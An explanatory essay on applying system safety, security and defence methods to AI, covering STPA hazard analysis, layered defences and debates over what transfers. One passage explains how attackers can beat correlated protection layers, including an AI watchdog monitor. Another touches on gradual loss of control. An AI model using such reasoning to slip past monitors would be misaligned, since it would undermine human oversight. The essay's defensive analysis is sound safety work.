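# System safety and AI: what carries over from information security, defence and other safety-critical industries

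## What safety engineers mean by a system, a hazard and an accident

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding and controlling hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisations, throughout the system's life. It grew out of American military aviation and missile programmes in the 1950s and 1960s and spread to spaceflight, medical devices and other fields where accidents can kill. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking the parts one at a time cannot establish it. Researchers have since proposed applying the discipline to artificial intelligence (AI), alongside methods from information security and defence, where people plan for intelligent opponents. Each method worked in its original industry for particular reasons, which may or may not hold for AI.

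### Losses, hazards and constraints

A safety analysis starts from the outcome to avoid. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, calls that outcome a loss and lets the people with a stake in the system decide what counts as one. Death and injury count, and a failed mission, polluted land or leaked data can too. (Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote or co-wrote much of the field's basic literature.) The handbook defines a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal. The analyst chooses where the system ends, and the most useful boundary includes whatever the designers have some control over.

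A hazard is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to distinguish a hazard from a loss. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material while the wind blows towards a nearby city. Those deaths are the loss. The release is the hazard because the engineers can control it, unlike the wind and perhaps the location of the city.

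A hazard must be a state the system should never enter. An aircraft being in flight is therefore not a hazard, even though it could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. Brake failure is not a hazard either, but one possible cause of a hazard such as a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle. An analyst who starts by writing down the cause will tend to overlook other ways of reaching the same state.

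A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy, and engineers derive it by inverting a hazard. If the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must keep at least that separation. Another constraint is that if they do come too close, the system must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a particular warning device. Leveson and Thomas want that choice left open because committing early to one solution can lead engineers to overlook a better one.

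### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

An accident can happen without anything breaking. Engineers call it a component failure when a part does not do what its specification requires. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody had designed them to stop a car in that distance.

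The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows that an accident can happen without any component failing. The spacecraft was descending on its engines, which its software had to shut down as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled a landing. When the legs unfolded, the sensors produced a burst of false signals, which was expected behaviour. The software registered a landing, as its requirements specified, and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would interact.

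Adding spares, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, would not have saved the lander. A spare computer running the same program would have received the same signal and cut the engines too.

Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes a chemical reactor in England that went wrong in a similar way. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control as it was if any fault occurred in the plant. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

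Leveson argues that if the engineers had foreseen this sequence, they would have changed the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve, rather than spend time estimating the sequence's probability. Reliability figures measure how often parts break at random, so they do not account for design errors like the one in the reactor.

Conversely, a safe system may have unreliable parts, provided that their failures do not put it into a hazardous state. A fail-safe design ensures that a broken part leaves the system in a harmless condition. A human operator who ignores the written procedure is also, strictly speaking, unreliable, but operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that were wrong for the situation.

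Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank is more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Many accidents still begin with a broken part, and she treats component failures as one class of cause among several.

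### Safety and security

Safety in the narrow sense concerns unintended harm, while security concerns deliberate harm. This difference affects how engineers calculate risk. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks and, if two valves stick for unrelated reasons, multiply their rates to estimate how often both will stick at once. That estimate does not apply to a saboteur, who will jam both valves if the attack requires it.

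Safety engineering and cyber security started from different problems. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s, when it focused on communications. People trying to stop missiles from exploding had little reason to share training or methods with people trying to protect messages, which probably explains a good part of the separation. McDermid notes that the two disciplines are still not well integrated, although engineers have long known that an attacker can cause an accident through a security hole. The trade magazine EEJournal (2017) reported that speakers from the safety world were aware of a gulf between the two sets of practitioners, which extended even to the words they use.

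Keeping the two apart causes problems, because a measure that serves one purpose can damage the other. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as specified and disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

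Some system safety engineers respond by widening the definition of an accident. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, include intentional losses as well as inadvertent ones, which makes security part of safety. There is a good case for this when both kinds of loss involve the same hazard, such as a chemical plant releasing poison because of a bad valve or an intruder. But engineers still need the security profession's methods to work out what an intruder can do, because identifying the hazard does not establish that.

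Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that the AI community uses "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms, whereas engineers of critical systems use it for the harm a system may do to its environment. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), people in technical and policy circles also often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably. So two people can agree that a model is safe when one means that it refuses to write malicious code and the other means that a hospital can rely on it for drug doses.

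### From missile silos to radiotherapy

Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. Most of the blame fell on pilots, but many flight engineers disagreed. They argued, as Leveson recounts in her white paper, that manufacturers had to design safety into an aircraft just as they did performance and stability. The phrase "system safety" may have first appeared in a 1954 paper that the aviation safety specialist C.O. Miller gave at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar.

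Accidents with ballistic missiles settled the argument, since there were no pilots to blame. Within 18 months of the Air Force's fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four exploded in their silos during tests. Leveson quotes an Air Force manual on one silo accident from this period. The designers of the silo's elevator had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, but had not considered that a missile that wasn't launched would have to be lowered again. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet. Then the missile dropped and exploded, turning a silo 40 feet across into a hole of about 100 feet. Fixing the deficiencies investigators found would have cost so much that the government retired the weapon system and accelerated its successor, the Minuteman.

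Up to then the normal practice had been "fly-fix-fly": investigate each accident, remove its cause, and fly again. Leveson says this served commercial aviation well, because airliner designs change slowly and the lessons of an accident still apply a decade later. But the missile programmes used new technology and allowed little testing, and with a nuclear warhead on board even the first accident was unacceptable, so engineers had to find the hazards before anything went wrong.

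In 1962 the Air Force issued the first military specification for system safety, and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme under contract. In June 1969 the Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard for all its purchases. The department dropped its military standards in 1994 and later brought this one back, in a form Leveson described in 2003 as watered down. NASA took up the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts at Cape Kennedy in 1967. Until then, its safety work had concentrated on protecting its workers from industrial injuries.

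Civilian nuclear power had instead relied on several independent barriers between the reactor and the public. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* lists this among the accidents that happened precisely because operators followed the instructions from their training. Herman Dieckamp, the utility's president, attributed much of the plant's vulnerability to poor feedback from earlier operating experience. The accident also led the sociologist Charles Perrow to his theory that some systems will produce accidents sooner or later.

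Then computers took over functions that hardware had performed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. No authority officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson based her account in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, on lawsuits, correspondence and government records.

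The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a metal filter absorbed most of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the filter in position, the patient received an enormous dose. Older machines had electromechanical interlocks that physically prevented this, but the manufacturer replaced many of them with software checks in the Therac-25.

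In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, corrected it, and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the prescribed dose of 180 rads. Such stops were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months later, had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in under a second.

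The manufacturer's safety analysis, three years earlier, had apparently excluded software errors. It assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, with no justification. The software had also worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, so its record looked reassuring.

The Therac-25 accidents only partly illustrate an accident without a failure, because the program did contain coding errors. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, call that unusual, since in most computer-related accidents the code meets its requirements, but the requirements are wrong. The previous model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that figured in the Tyler deaths, but it had kept its hardware interlocks and injured nobody. For this reason, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, insists that software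 is neither safe nor unsafe on its own. *Engineering a Safer World* turns such observations into a general theory of accidents, known as STAMP, in which losses come from inadequate control and not only from broken parts.

### How the ideas reached AI

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that programmers write. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending requests. Alignment is the work of making models and agents pursue what the people responsible for them intend.

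Writers on alignment were drawing analogies with computer security by 2017. Dobbe (2022) used the system safety tradition more fully in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI. He criticised research under the name of AI safety for concentrating on the model, its data and its objective, and neglecting the setting in which people use the model. He counts the people and institutions around a model as parts of the AI system. In predictive policing, for example, developers may remove a measurable bias from a model's output, but officers may still use the output to make more arrests in districts they already over-police. Those arrests then become training data for the next model.

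Dobbe also discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a truck crossing the highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not" identify the crossing truck, so the system did not fail in the engineers' sense. The board also found that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. The car was in a hazardous state well before any truck appeared, because it could not detect crossing traffic and nothing made the driver watch the road.

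Dobbe wrote before AI agents were widely used, and his examples are models that advise or assist people. An agent makes the system's boundary harder to draw, because the analyst must also consider its tools and any machine it can reach through them. By 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, included one idea from the older industries, that of layering several protections in case one fails.

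The older vocabulary does not fit AI models perfectly. Leveson observes that there can be no failure if nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, because any behaviour is then acceptable. The lander's software had written requirements that an investigator could compare with what it did. Developers of a general-purpose AI model can state aims for it, but they cannot list the correct output for every request, so it is often unclear whether a harmful output is a component failure. An engineer can still define a hazard without a full specification of the model, for example by saying that a hospital system must never deliver a lethal dose.

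## The general lessons that are said to carry over to AI

Since 2022, safety engineers, security testers and AI researchers have published lists of lessons that AI developers could take from older industries. The lists overlap heavily but conflict in a few places, so a developer could not follow all of them at once.

### The published lists

Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson. Two apply her point that reliability is not the same as safety, one to parts and the other to software. The other five are that a chain of events is a poor explanation of an accident, that a probability is often a poor description of a risk, that operators make errors because of the environment they work in, that systems drift towards higher risk over time, and that blame makes it harder to understand what happened.

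He illustrates the lesson about operators with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that her conduct was the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers badly, and for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces.

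Another of Dobbe's cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Dobbe analyses it in terms of control. Anyone or anything that controls a process needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, feedback about the state of the process, and a model of how the process behaves. The benefits system could act on families, but it used illegitimate inputs and did not represent what a false accusation would do to them.

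The second list comes from computer security. *Security Mindset* (2022) draws lessons for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It is by elspood, a pseudonymous tester who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. Software is protected against a kind of failure only if somebody designs the protection in, so elspood asked developers to write at least three "abuser stories" for each new feature, each describing a way to misuse it. For example, a customer might try to pay minus $100 and collect a refund.

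In Elspood's experience, support from management was also the best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. Elspood did not measure the link between management support and defects, but was well placed to notice it after two decades of testing other people's software.

The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025), by the director of the Center for AI Safety, sets out eight principles of safe design. Redundancy means having a backup for each critical function. Separation of duties means that nobody controls a whole process alone, and least privilege gives each person or program only the access its task needs. Hendrycks uses a lift as an example of a fail-safe. The tension in the cable holds the emergency brakes open, so they clamp shut if the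 cable snaps. Transparency means that operators know enough about the system to use it safely. Negative feedback damps a change before it grows out of control, antifragility means growing stronger from past failures, and defence in depth combines several protections because each has weaknesses.

The earlier paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argued that safety-critical industries share design principles that could make AI safer. Hendrycks adds suggestions for applying them. Most are things to build, such as a switch that shuts off every running copy of a model, or several specialised models in place of one general model.

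The longest list belongs to Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, who match more than 100 strategies to systems built on large language models (LLMs), the AI models that produce text. They begin with the usual calculation of risk:

R = Σ fᵢ cᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often bad event i happens in a year and cᵢ is the damage it does each time. To add up the products, an engineer must be able to list the events. Nobody can list them for a new technology facing opponents who adapt, so Gutfraind and Bier collected strategies that work without these numbers. Some are familiar to programmers, but others are rare in software, such as the checkride, in which an experienced co-pilot evaluates each new operator.

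Gutfraind and a colleague tried the catalogue on a deployed LLM system, looking for ways to reduce its false statements. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the project team had already considered or adopted another 31%. That is a decent yield for a checklist, but the figures don't measure how many false statements the strategies prevented. Gutfraind and Bier also use an LLM to match strategies to a project, though they acknowledge that its raw suggestions are usually infeasible or too complex.

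### Six claims and where they conflict

Most of the items on these lists reduce to six claims. The clearest statements of two of them come from other sources. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, ranks the options for dealing with a hazard in order of preference: eliminating it, making it less likely, controlling it when it occurs, and limiting the damage. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI in defence and other safety-critical systems must satisfy the assurance frameworks that already apply there. Assurance is the work of justifying confidence in a system before people depend on it.

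| Lesson | Source industry | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety belongs to the whole system | Aerospace, automated plants | Dobbe; Hendrycks |
| Plan for an opponent | Computer security, military science, counter-terrorism | *Security Mindset*; Gutfraind and Bier |
| Use independent layers | Nuclear power, aviation, computer security | Hendrycks; Gutfraind and Bier |
| Remove hazards instead of patching them | Aerospace, computer security | Leveson; Dobbe; *Security Mindset* |
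| Demand positive evidence of safety | Defence, nuclear power | Khlaaf and West; *Security Mindset* |
| Organisations and incentives decide the outcome | Aviation, healthcare, nuclear power, computer security | Dobbe; *Security Mindset*; Gutfraind and Bier |

The agreement is weaker than the table suggests. Hendrycks recommends counting the "nines" of reliability, so a system that works 99.9% of the time has three. Dobbe's first lesson is that reliability is the wrong thing to measure. Hendrycks partly answers this objection by warning that the nines measure only how often a system errs, not how much harm the errors do. But counting errors would still have missed the flaw in the Mars Polar Lander, whose software did what its requirements specified.

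Elspood's and Dobbe's lists also conflict on blame. Elspood approved of an employer who threatened to fire developers, while Dobbe wants people to report problems without fear. The two may be compatible if the threat applies only to someone who knowingly hides a defect, but a company that adopts both lists will have to decide what people can be fired for.

The lists also treat evidence differently. Elspood thinks real assurance would need formal proof, meaning a mathematical demonstration that a program behaves as required, and that the halting problem puts this out of reach. The halting problem is the result that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. Elspood is too pessimistic about ordinary software, because engineers do prove things about programs that they wrote with proof in mind. The worry is fairer for AI models, which nobody writes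 line by line. Elspood's fallback is to split a complex system into compartments that people can reason about separately. Nuclear and aerospace companies instead require written safety cases, have people independent of the designers challenge them, and hold named individuals legally accountable for decisions that affect safety.

### The condition for transfer

Whether a lesson from another industry will work for AI depends on why it worked there. Each claim that a lesson carries over therefore needs a condition for transfer, meaning whatever had to be true in that industry for the lesson to hold. If a given AI system also meets the condition, there is good reason to expect the lesson to work. Otherwise, the developer has to create the condition or drop the lesson.

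Treating safety as a property of the whole system requires someone who knows what the system is and has authority over enough of it. An aircraft manufacturer knows what system it is building, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a hospital has connected the model to patient records. The hospital, in turn, cannot change the model.

To plan for an opponent, defenders need some idea of what it can do. Security testers have this because they have spent decades cataloguing the ways software breaks. People disagree about whether the AI model itself should count as an opponent, and defenders who include it have much less history to draw on.

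Designers can remove a hazard only if they can change the design without defeating its purpose. Elspood looked for ways to make whole classes of error impossible in web applications and found workable ones for roughly 80% of vulnerabilities. One class disappeared when web developers no longer had direct access to the computer's memory, which they did not need. Elspood doubts that AI researchers would accept similar limits on what their systems can do.

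Positive evidence of safety requires a stated use and behaviour regular enough for tests and analysis to predict. Engineers of critical systems such as flight controls get much of their confidence from understanding how the software works inside, because no practical amount of testing can demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Developers of AI models don't have that understanding.

The claim about organisations also holds only if the people who could have prevented a failure suffer from it. Elspood points to the retailer TJX, which had one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. Customers bear much of the harm from a breach, so a company can neglect security and still do well. Urging such a company to improve its culture will probably achieve little unless a regulator, an insurer or a court changes the consequences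 of neglect.

The lesson about layers holds only if the layers fail independently. It is the easiest lesson to test because Hendrycks gives a numerical example. He suggests that each added layer often removes about 90% of the remaining risk, and imagines three layers around an AI model. The first is fine-tuning, or further training, to make the model refuse harmful requests. The second is an "artificial conscience" that discourages actions bad for human wellbeing, and the third is a watchdog program that monitors the model in use.

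Suppose a system with three layers of defence faces 1,000 attempts to cause harm. The first layer lets 100 through, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1, so the system stops 99.9% of the attempts. Hendrycks computes the number of nines as k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the system's probability of success. Here p = 0.999, so k = 3, or one nine per layer.

The calculation that three layers let through only 1 of 1,000 harmful attempts assumes that each layer stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. Testing the layers one at a time shows only that each stops 90% of all attempts. The 100 attempts that get past the first layer are not a random sample. They may be the best disguised, and the same disguises may work against the other layers. If the second and third layers each stop only half of what reaches them, 25 attempts get through and the system has about 1.6 nines.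 If all three layers miss the same 100 attempts, the second and third contribute nothing and the system has only one nine. The individual layers would have the same test scores in all three cases.

| What the later layers stop | Harmful attempts that succeed, out of 1,000 | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of what reaches them | 1 | 3 |
| 50% of what reaches them | 25 | 1.6 |
| Nothing that beat the first layer | 100 | 1 |

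In a power station, engineers make protections more independent by building them differently, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both a mechanical valve and an electrical sensor. Layers of protection in an AI system are not automatically independent, because several of them may themselves be AI models with similar training, and an attacker will search for one input that gets past them all. To make the layers more independent, Gutfraind and Bier recommend filters of different kinds, but they warn that overlapping safety systems can introduce new failures, as happened at Three Mile Island. The lesson therefore carries over to a particular set of layers only once someone has tested them together against attempts designed to beat them all, and until then the developer should not multiply the layers' failure probabilities.

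### Disagreement over how much transfers

Some critics think AI needs no special treatment. Two of them, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. Khlaaf specialises in critical systems such as nuclear plants and energy grids, according to *Computer Says Kill*, from the podcast Computer Says Maybe. Khlaaf and West argue that AI has no risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society is willing to bear. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have substituted their own tolerances, which they justify by an arms race and by speculative existential risks.

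Khlaaf and West call it "safety revisionism" when technologists replace established methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives that make military adoption easier. They conclude that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on, are "no exception" to the rules for safety-critical and defence systems.

Khlaaf and West's argument is strong where rules already exist. A weapon or a reactor does not become less dangerous because one of its parts is new, and if nobody can produce the evidence a standard requires, the natural conclusion is to leave the part out. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that millions of people use for unrelated tasks, because no older industry has set a threshold for such a product. They would presumably answer that the public should set one rather than the companies, which is a reasonable demand.

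In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes the related complaint that the field has defined its subject too narrowly. He was responding to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed. Its glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters. This definition leaves out the people who use the system. The report defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, which Dobbe regards as a definition of reliability.

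Dobbe gives examples of a reliable system that is unsafe and an unreliable one that is safe. A government may persecute people using a facial recognition system that identifies them accurately every time. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get updated measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. He also objects to describing malfunctions as "unintended" by users. Once developers know that a model malfunctions in a certain setting, they can foresee the harm, while an ordinary user usually can't.

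Dobbe also argues that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety requirements come from a particular use and a general-purpose model has no particular use. He adds that developers, encouraged by competition, keep adding software to correct a model's outputs when they should reconsider the design. For many safety-critical settings, he would use simpler models built for the task, or no AI at all. Hendrycks similarly suggests using several narrow models, because this would also separate duties.

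*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, extends the criticism to the field's usual tools, including alignment training, benchmarks, filters and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. It argues that many of these methods confuse safety with better functioning and leave responsibility with front-line developers or consumers.

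Dobbe's criticism of the definitions is convincing, but "stuck" overstates the case. The *International AI Safety Report* says that system safety engineering must consider every part of a general-purpose AI system and the context around it. Dobbe acknowledges this and complains, fairly, that the executive summary omits the point. Work on models is also still necessary when safety is defined at the level of the system. If an AI agent can reach other people's computers, what the model tends to do there is part of the hazard, and the institution that deployed it may have few other ways of controlling it.

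Others expect the methods to transfer with adaptation. Dobbe himself took this view in an earlier chapter, warning that it would be naive to think his strategies "can be straightforwardly applied" to systems as flexible as AI. Hendrycks says that some of his principles may be less useful or even counterproductive for some systems, and he attaches a warning to antifragility. Learning from experience improves an organisation that knows what counts as an improvement, but Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, went on learning from whoever talked to it. It began to post racist and sexist remarks and was offline within 16 hours.

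Adapting a method to AI can also leave little of it but the name. Engineers build lifts to hold much more than the expected load, and call the excess strength a factor of safety. Gutfraind and Bier propose a similar margin in choosing training data, to reduce the risk of copyright violations or of data that someone has tampered with. This caution is sensible, but a developer can't calculate the margin as a lift engineer can, because a training set has no measurable equivalents of load and cable strength.

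The most pessimistic view is that the lessons transfer poorly to the most capable systems. Elspood estimates that securing software is several orders of magnitude easier than aligning an AGI, and the industry has not yet managed to secure software. Programmers learned to fix common flaws properly only after seeing many examples of each. One organisation, for instance, responded to every attack by adding another filter. Elspood doesn't expect to have that many examples to learn from with an AGI, because the first real failure could kill everyone.

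This argument does not apply to AI systems whose failures people can survive and study. Early missile engineers also faced the risk of a first accident too severe to accept, but they knew what a fuel tank and a warhead could do. Elspood's pessimism rests on the expectation that nobody will be able to list what a machine more capable than its designers could do.

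## Finding hazards by mapping who controls what

A company can map who gives an AI agent orders, what the agent can change, and what information comes back to the people in charge, even though it can't list everything the agent might do. Leveson built a theory of accidents and a method of hazard analysis around this kind of map, and since 2025 several groups have tried the method on AI agents.

### The control loop

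Dobbe's analysis of the Dutch benefits scandal used Leveson's idea of a controller, which is a person, team or program that sends commands to a process and gets feedback about its state. Leveson and Thomas describe a controller as having a process model, which is what it takes to be true about the process, and a control algorithm, which is the rule for choosing commands on that basis. An aircraft's automatic braking system, for instance, gets feedback about wheel speed and the weight on the wheels. If its process model then shows that the aircraft is on the ground, its control algorithm applies the brakes. When the controller is a person, engineers usually call the process model a mental model.

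An accident can begin with a process model that doesn't match reality. When a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow in 2012, it touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. In the software's process model the aircraft was still flying, so the software kept the thrust reversers shut, because reversing the engines in flight is dangerous. The pilots' process model was also wrong. They assumed the reversers were working as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

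Most systems contain many such loops, and the control structure is a drawing of them all. In aviation, air traffic control directs the crew, the crew directs the aircraft's automation, and the automation applies the brakes. Commands run down the drawing and feedback runs up. An arrow shows that somebody can send a command, but the recipient may not obey it. Pilots, for example, may refuse an instruction from the ground if following it would endanger the flight. The drawing can also extend upwards to managers, insurers and regulators, who control the people below them through budgets, premiums and rules.

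Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to missing or wrong control. The older model treats an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, pressure bursts the weakened wall, and fragments injure somebody. An engineer using the older model tries to break the chain, perhaps with thicker metal or a barrier. An engineer using STAMP would also ask who was responsible for keeping the pressure below what the metal could bear, and how they could have found out that the metal had weakened.

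Leveson and Thomas say that STAMP leaves out no causes. This breadth makes the theory hard to refute, because an investigator can describe almost any accident as inadequate control. A fairer test is whether methods built on STAMP find things engineers would otherwise miss. The two main methods are STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), used before an accident, and CAST, used after one.

### The four steps, applied to a coding agent

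STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for commands that would be unsafe, and work out why those commands might occur. For example, a company might keep its customers' subscriptions in a live production database. A coding agent can draft changes to this database but may run them only after an engineer approves.

The company decides that customers must not lose a service they have paid for, and that their records must not be permanently lost. One hazard that could lead to either loss is that the production database lacks the records of active customers. "The agent deletes the wrong records" is too narrow to be the hazard, because it names only one cause. The matching safety constraint is that the database must always hold active customers' records.

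For the control structure, the analysts write down who can command what, and what each controller finds out.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering manager | Sets the rules on which changes need approval | Reports of problems from engineers |
| Engineer | Assigns tasks, approves or rejects changes, stops the agent | The proposed change, the agent's summary, the result |
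| Coding agent | Runs approved changes | Query results and error messages |
| Billing team | Starts a program that edits account records | Progress reports from that program |

The table shows that the billing team and the agent can change the same records, but the engineer who supervises the agent gets no feedback about what the billing team is doing. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the control structure can make such flaws "painfully obvious" before the main analysis begins.

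The analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to the hazard.

| How the command is unsafe | Engineer approves a change | Agent runs a change |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Engineer does not approve an urgent repair while a fault is deleting records | Agent does not put records back after removing them to rebuild a table |
| Given when it is unsafe | Engineer approves a deletion that covers active customers | Agent runs a deletion on the live database when the approval was for a test copy |
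| Wrong time or order | Engineer approves a deletion before the latest backup has finished | Agent runs an approved deletion after the selection of records has changed |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because approval is a single act | Agent stops a transfer of records before all of them have moved |

Every entry includes the circumstances that make the command unsafe. "Agent runs a deletion" would be useless on its own, because sometimes the company wants a deletion. The analysts keep an entry even if the company has a safeguard against it, such as a backup, because STPA is a worst-case method and the backup might not work.

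The last step is to explain how an unsafe command could come about, such as the agent running an approved deletion after the selection of records has changed. In the afternoon, the agent proposes to delete every account marked "inactive", which at that point covers 400 accounts left over from tests. The engineer checks them and approves, but the deletion waits until 2 a.m. because company rules reserve large changes for quiet hours. In the evening, the billing team starts moving 30,000 paying customers to a new payment system. Its program marks each account inactive during the move so that nobody pays twice. At 2 a.m. the agent deletes all 30,400 accounts now marked inactive.

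Every part did what its specification required. The engineer checked the right accounts, the agent ran the exact command the engineer had approved, and the billing program marked accounts as its designers intended. A more accurate agent would have deleted the same 30,400 accounts, and a second engineer reviewing the change that afternoon would have seen the same 400 accounts, all safe to delete. The engineer's process model was correct when they approved the command but wrong by 2 a.m., and the system had no feedback that could have corrected it.

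A broken part can also lead to the same unsafe command. A connection may fail just after a deletion, so that the agent never receives confirmation and runs the command again later, when it matches different accounts. Analysts also look for safe commands that have no effect, such as an engineer's order to stop that arrives after the database has started deleting. For security, they also consider whether an attacker could have falsified the feedback or blocked the command.

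The analysts can derive a requirement from the overnight deletion, which is that the agent must not run an approved deletion unless it would remove the same records that the engineer approved. The company could meet this requirement by rechecking the list at 2 a.m., making approvals expire, or stopping the two teams from changing accounts on the same night. STPA gives the designers a specific requirement to meet but does not determine which of these options is best.

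### What fault trees and failure mode analysis find

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly start from things that break. Fault tree analysis begins with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose the permanent loss of customer records requires both a bad deletion, with a 10% chance in a given year, and an unusable backup, with a 1% chance. If the two are independent, the analyst joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If either event alone were enough, the analyst would use an "or" gate and get 1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.109, or about 11%.

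Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists each component, the ways it can fail, and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. For the database, the list would include a dead disk, a dropped connection and a backup program that doesn't start. FMEA is a good way to decide which parts need a spare.

The overnight deletion doesn't fit naturally into an FMEA, because no component failed. An analyst could add "approval is out of date" to a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, because the method has no step for finding it. Leveson and Thomas argue that both techniques depend on studying the parts separately and combining the results. This works if the parts behave the same alone as together and don't affect each other through feedback, which was close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of earlier decades.

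The University of Graz in Austria has a flight simulator with the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but in the simulator the pedals keep breaking. The cause is missing feedback. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software doesn't reproduce the movement, so pilots keep pressing the pedals. Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the software. An analyst working from component failures would probably recommend stronger pedals or better-trained pilots instead.

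STPA gives no probabilities, so the company can't use it to decide whether to keep two backups or three. A control structure also leaves out most physical relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how a fire would spread between them. The analysts could draw two backup servers without noticing that they share a room. The company would do well to use a fault tree for its disks and STPA for its approvals.

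AI agents give further reasons to look beyond the older methods. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered fault trees, FMEA and several related methods but set them aside, partly because fault trees and similar methods assume an identifiable triggering event. People may lose control of an AI system gradually, without such an event.

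### What the method has found in AI systems

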